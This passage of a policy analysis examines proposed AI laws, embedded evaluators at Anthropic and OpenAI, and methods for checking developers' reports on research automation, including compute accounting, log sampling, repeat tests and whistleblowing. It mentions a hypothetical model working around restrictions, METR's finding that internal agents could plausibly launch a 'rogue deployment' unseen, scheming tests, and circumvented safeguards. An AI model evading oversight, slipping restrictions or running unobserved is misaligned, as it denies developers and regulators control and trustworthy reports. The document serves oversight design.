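Developers have published their own plans for federal law. OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June comes closest to requiring a report on research speedup, since it calls for a law that would make companies publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that the blueprint relies on methods that do not yet exist.

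Khan's objection is weaker now than it was in June, because OpenAI, Anthropic and METR have since published measurements of research automation or speedup. But there is still no agreement on which of these figures would show that the loop of self-improvement had started, or how high they would have to be. A law that only told companies to track their "progress" would let each company choose the measure that suited it. Congress could require companies to report a few things that can be counted now, such as how they divide their computing power, and wait to require estimates of speedup until the methods improve.

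Anthropic wrote a confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays the draft's contents. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws. A spokesperson said it reflected the policy framework Anthropic had been promoting since June.

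Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each company and its frontier models. The company could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. If they found one of the listed risks to be imminent, they would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of the end of the assessment. An evaluator who found such a risk in the first week of a two-month assessment could apparently wait until the end to report it, which seems far too long for an imminent danger.

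Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The second claim is persuasive if the draft's narrow test would replace the broader powers officials already use. Faster AI research alone would not meet that test, however large the speedup.

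The developers also disagree among themselves about compulsory outside evaluation, as Anthropic's split from Google and OpenAI over the Massachusetts proposal showed.

### Voluntary reviews and the SI Force

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 at the start of June. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the order created a voluntary framework for frontier developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before deployment. Unlike Biden's 2023 order, it does not require companies to report large training runs.

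The administration has used compulsion elsewhere. Mills also reports that in June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. Mills describes this as the first direct use of export controls on a model's weights. Export licences give officials strong leverage over a company that sells abroad, but they cover where a model goes, so officials learn little from them about how the company's own researchers use it.

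By December the reviews seem to have become less voluntary than the order suggests. Hashim and colleagues write that licensing under the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They also report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

No act of Congress requires developers to hire those auditors, so the deadline presumably depends on whether companies are willing to cooperate and how else the government can pressure them. It may change little for Anthropic, which had already let METR examine its research acceleration. It could matter more for developers that have published almost nothing about their use of AI in research, but only if the auditors examine internal use and can report what they find to the government. A future president could also drop the requirement as quickly as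 Trump ended Biden's reporting duty.

### Too many duties, or too few

Opponents of new duties worry about cost, conflicting rules and slower innovation. The cost is easy to exaggerate. If the FRONTIER Act's reports and audits cost a company $10 million a year, a deliberately high figure, that would be 3% of the average $333 million a year that the smallest "large" developer spends on AI. For the smallest "very large" developer, it would be 0.3%. Delay is a more serious concern, particularly under a licensing law, because a company might have to leave a finished model unused while it waited for approval.

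The complaint about conflicting rules also has some merit. A company could soon be sending similar summaries to three states and a federal office, each with its own form. But Congress could solve this by making the states accept the federal form while still letting them ask for more. The SAFE AI Act would let states go further than the federal rules, and Maloy, a Republican from Utah, gave that as one of her reasons for supporting it.

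Some supporters of oversight would keep the government out of the testing itself. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that the tests needed to call a powerful model safe do not exist yet. It therefore proposes licensing private verifiers, to draw money and talent into developing those tests, instead of simply funding CAISI to run tests. Khan's criticism of OpenAI starts from a similar shortage. The shortage is a reason against writing a precise safety standard into law today, but it is also a reason to collect data, since researchers can hardly improve measurements of internal research without it.

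Others object that disclosure is not enough. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs said "No industry gets to police itself" and complained that companies write their own rules while their models break into other companies' systems. Schiff makes the same argument from social media, where Congress let companies regulate themselves. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* supports the July FRONTIER Act but says it would mainly give the government visibility. Hashim and colleagues call the revised version the least prescriptive of the three December bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

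The July text went beyond disclosure. Commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and licensed verifiers would judge whether a very large developer's precautions were adequate. But the bill defined precautions as adequate if they made a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expected its model to cure diseases could use that definition to justify a great deal of risk, and could also count faster AI research as a benefit.

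Binding standards also require a way to detect breaches. A rule that people must approve every change to a model's training code would achieve little if officials never learned that the developer had dropped the approvals. If officials learned this from a quarterly filing but had no power to order the approvals restored, they could only ask the company to reconsider.

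## How reports could be checked

A filing can mislead officials in several ways. Autonomous work by Kestrel, the hypothetical internal model, grew to 48% of the computing power spent on most research. Kestrel's developer could knowingly report 20%, or it could define "autonomous" narrowly and truthfully report 25%. It could also report on its commercial models and leave Kestrel out, or an employee could make a mistake in a spreadsheet.

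METR found a mistake in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In a group of 16, a single answer shifts the result by about six percentage points.

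No single check would catch every kind of problem.

| Check | Good at catching | Weak against |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessors | Favourable definitions, honest errors | Systems outside the scope they agreed with the company |
| Government examiners | Omitted systems, favourable definitions | Anything they lack the staff to examine |
| Compute reconciliation | Large omissions, false totals | Misdescribed uses |
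| Samples of logs and code records | False numbers, honest errors | Rare events |
| Repeat tests | False or mistaken test scores | Claims about how staff use a model |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate falsehoods and omissions | Errors nobody has noticed |
| Liability for false statements | Deliberate falsehoods | Vague wording, favourable definitions |

### METR's staff at Anthropic

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access close to that of staff. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on a company's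 procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal system, which testing the model cannot show.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. So it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessment team.

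Anthropic gives independent researchers the same level of access as employees and cannot veto what they publish, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

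METR began assessing Anthropic's research speedup in August, apparently under broader terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic redacted so much that METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on this assessment. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Even so, METR estimated a speedup of about two times but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. If people with this much access are so uncertain, a regulator should not treat an inaccurate speedup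 estimate as a false statement, though it can insist that the company give a range.

### What METR learned that the public could not

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report is the clearest example of what reviewers can learn from access to unpublished information. METR read the private version of the report and a lot of other unpublished data, so it knew that the company's public claim of a speedup below 2x rested on an estimate only just below 2x.

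The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, so an auditor checking only for false numbers would have passed it. METR could object because it saw how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was about it. Officials who receive only a company's conclusion can't see such details any more than the public can, even if the filing is confidential.

In its review of the February report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence. It was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by the lack of public reports of the model automating a whole field of research. An assessor who can only check a report against the company's records would not have had that evidence. METR also expected Anthropic to correct the public version, so the review apparently improved the report.

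### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower than that. The table draws on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and on announcements by two of the assessors, Apollo Research (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026) and Transluce (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

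| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's controls in training, tests or internal use | Six people for four months, with restrictions on publishing what employees tell them |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside the model | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
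| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and cheating | Six weeks, with no right to publish results on internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.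 If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That is reasonable for a pilot. But none of the four assignments covers how much of OpenAI's research is done by AI or how fast the research is going, so all four assessors could finish their work without checking the company's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

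Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish the results, so governments may not see them. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A law could require OpenAI to send the same document to a regulator, so that officials could read it without it being disclosed to competitors.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw, but there is less reason to wait when assessors find that a published figure is misleading, because people will keep relying on the figure in the meantime.

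### Independence and pay

METR takes no payment from Anthropic, although the company let it use its models for free for the autumn assessment. METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), METR's money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing power and must approve each member of the Transluce team.

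An assessor that refuses payment may still not be fully independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

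The last objection is the most serious. METR has published findings unfavorable to Anthropic, which suggests that friendships have not silenced it so far. But nobody knows how either side would behave if METR concluded that a valuable model was too dangerous to use, and an assessor that could lose access has a reason to hesitate before saying so.

Goodfire has a different kind of conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and he compares Goodfire's assessment to contract work. OpenAI's rules do cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

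Staffing looks solvable. If one assessment takes two and a half people most of a quarter, assessing six developers every quarter would take about 15 people. A government could easily pay them, but it would be harder to find 15 people who understand frontier research and have no friends or former colleagues at the companies.

ARI's blueprint proposes three stages for deciding who chooses the assessor, a question that will matter more widely now that the White House's SI Force has told developers to hire auditors by the end of December. ARI would start with government examiners alone, because it thinks no healthy market of private verifiers exists. Later, each developer could choose an accredited verifier for each kind of risk, while the government also did its own examination. Eventually, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another, so that comparing them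 would show whether the developer's choice was consistently more lenient.

Assessors who know companies' secrets also become targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but a developer can fairly cite such incidents as a reason to require assessors to work on the developer's premises and machines.

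### Examiners with legal powers

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. The working arrangements are similar, but a bank cannot make its examiners leave. ARI proposes a standing government team inside AI developers, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of big banks. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside the companies.

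ARI wants these examiners to work alongside others who test the models, because testers can find that a model crossed a danger threshold and the developer did nothing about it, while examiners can find that the developer never ran its tests. An examiner checking a report on internal use could ask for a list of every model running on the company's computers and compare it with the report. This is probably the most direct way to find an omitted system, but an assessor with a narrow contract might have no right to ask for the list.

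Examiners would check whether the developer followed its safety framework, as Illinois's audits will, and would also judge whether the framework was good enough. ARI would never delegate that second judgement to private firms. It expects the government to have more trouble handling the volume of work than finding the expertise it needs, and asks for dedicated funding and hiring powers. New York's office hired its first full-time employee in September, which suggests that expertise could also be scarce at first.

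### Making the computing power add up

A developer cannot use more computing power than its chips deliver, so the uses it reports should add up to roughly that amount. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, and they run at 40% of that peak. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, they deliver

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

The developer then files these figures for the quarter.

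| Reported use | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Experiments | 0.6 × 10^26 |
| Internal inference | 0.2 × 10^26 |
| Serving customers | 0.4 × 10^26 |
| Total reported | 2.8 × 10^26 |
| Delivered by the chips | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| Unexplained | 0.3 × 10^26 |

The gap is about a tenth of the total and could be harmless, since it would disappear if the chips had averaged 36% of their peak instead of 40%. But if the developer had left out its experiments and internal inference, it would have reported only 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP. That figure would imply that the chips averaged about 26% of peak, and officials should ask why. The missing 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP would be enough to train a model above the American threshold.

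Small uses fall within the margin of error. The 10,000 copies in the earlier example would use about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a quarter, or 0.5% of this cluster's output. Officials could detect such uses more easily by counting chip-hours, because chips doing inference often run at a lower share of their peak. The copies would need about 2,000 chips, or 2% of the cluster's chip-hours. Officials also wouldn't have to guess how efficiently the chips ran.

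Officials would need to know how many chips the company really has, including rented ones. Invoices and leases can show this, and electricity bills can show roughly whether the chips were running. For example, 100,000 Nvidia H100s, each rated at 700 watts, would alone draw up to 70 megawatts.

The calculation cannot show what the inference was for, because agents designing Kestrel's successor and staff summarising meetings may use the same model on the same chips. A company could give officials an accurate total and still describe its automated research as routine office work, and someone would have to examine the work to find out. The calculation also cannot settle whether reinforcement learning counts as training or inference, a question behind some of the loopholes in compute thresholds.

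### Sampling logs and code records

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that AI agents' work is easier to audit than equivalent human work because agents leave extensive logs, including written reasoning. Continuous monitoring, which employees would be unlikely to accept, is also feasible for agents.

Examiners can check a reported figure against a random sample instead of reading every output. Suppose Kestrel's developer reports that people examined 6.4% of its outputs during the quarter. An examiner picks 1,000 outputs at random and finds that people examined only 40. If the reported figure were right, about 95% of such samples would contain between 49 and 79 examined outputs. The shortfall is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and the examiner can ask the company to explain it.

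The same sample is nearly useless for finding rare events. Kestrel worked around a restriction in 11 of 30,000 logged tasks, so a random sample of 1,000 would miss all 11 about 69% of the time. Finding such cases requires a targeted search, which is closer to what METR will do with OpenAI's reinforcement learning run.

A sample also tells examiners little if the logs are incomplete, and here the compute figures can help. If all 0.2 × 10^26 FLOP of internal inference ran on a model with 10^11 active parameters, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the logs should cover about

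(2 × 10^25) / (2 × 10^11) = 10^14 tokens.

If they covered only a tenth of that, either some logs would be missing or the company would have misreported which models it used.

Examiners can use code records to test a company's claims about human review. The records usually show who proposed a change, who approved it and how long the approval took. An employee who approved a thousand lines of training code after 20 seconds probably did not read them, even if the company counted the change as reviewed. Examiners would still need to interview staff, because a slow approval does not prove that the review was careful.

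### Running the tests again

Test scores are among the easiest figures to verify, because someone else can repeat the test. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute could do this if the developer gave them the same version of the model and the same inference compute per task. Otherwise the scores might differ even if everyone had been honest. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

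Governments have already tested more than finished products. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI gave both institutes access to unpublished versions of their safeguards. The testers found weaknesses, and the companies used those findings to strengthen the safeguards.

Between March and June 2026, METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also draws on unpublished information about how the companies used these models. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run autonomously without people knowing.

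Assessors who work across several companies can also find problems that an assessor at one company cannot resolve. For example, METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration fell when METR included other developers' models. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Repeating the older tests under the same conditions at each company might show which explanation is right.

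However, repeat testing provides little evidence about whether AI leads a quarter of a company's research. Agreement between two evaluators also does not prove that a model behaves the same way at work as it does in tests.

### Employees and the courts

Staff are most likely to know that a filing leaves out a system. ARI proposes protecting whistleblowers by law and letting their disclosures trigger an unscheduled examination. Without that examination, officials would have to weigh an employee's word against the company's.

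Employees cannot report a false figure in a confidential filing they have never seen. A law could require the company to show each section to the staff who run the systems it describes. This would spread some sensitive information more widely inside the company, but those employees already know most of it. Employees would also need a way to contact the regulator directly. At OpenAI, someone outside Apollo's approved list who wants to raise a concern cannot have a substantive conversation with the assessors until the company knows about it.

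Liability gives companies a reason to get the numbers right, but the reason is weak if the fine is small. Anthropic is planning a stock market listing that could value it at more than $2 trillion, IT之家 reports. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is less than a two-millionth of that. If officials detected one false statement in ten, the expected fine for each would be at most $100,000.

Making an individual responsible might work better. The chief executives of companies listed in the United States must personally certify their quarterly accounts, and ARI already wants each AI developer to name an officer responsible for its safety framework. The same officer could certify the figures on research automation. Liability should apply to records that the company can count. It should apply to estimates only if the company does not believe them or hides how it made them. Otherwise, lawyers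 would advise companies to give ranges too wide to be wrong.

These measures do little to stop a company from choosing definitions that favour it. A company that openly uses a narrow meaning of "autonomous" has not lied, and an employee who disagrees with the definition may have nothing illegal to report. The regulator has to define such terms in advance and have somebody check how the company applies them.

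### Developers abroad

Nearly all the leading AI developers are based outside the European Union. The European Commission can demand documents from companies that sell in Europe and can fine them, but its officials would need the company's cooperation or help from American authorities to enter an office in San Francisco and read the logs.

American officials have even less access to Chinese developers. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in the spring, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the leading systems, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Officials can download and test any model a foreign company openly releases, but they cannot make the company disclose which stronger models its staff are using. An employee there who told them might be prosecuted rather than protected.

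Outsiders can estimate a foreign company's computing power from public information, such as chip sales and the size of its data centres, but with large errors. If the company has 70,000 to 130,000 of the chips in the example, running at 30% to 50% of their peak, they could deliver from 1.6 × 10^26 to 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP in a quarter. Without a report from the company, outsiders also have nothing to compare the total with. An agreement between governments could provide for reports and inspections on both sides, but each country would have to let the other's inspectors near some of its most closely guarded research.
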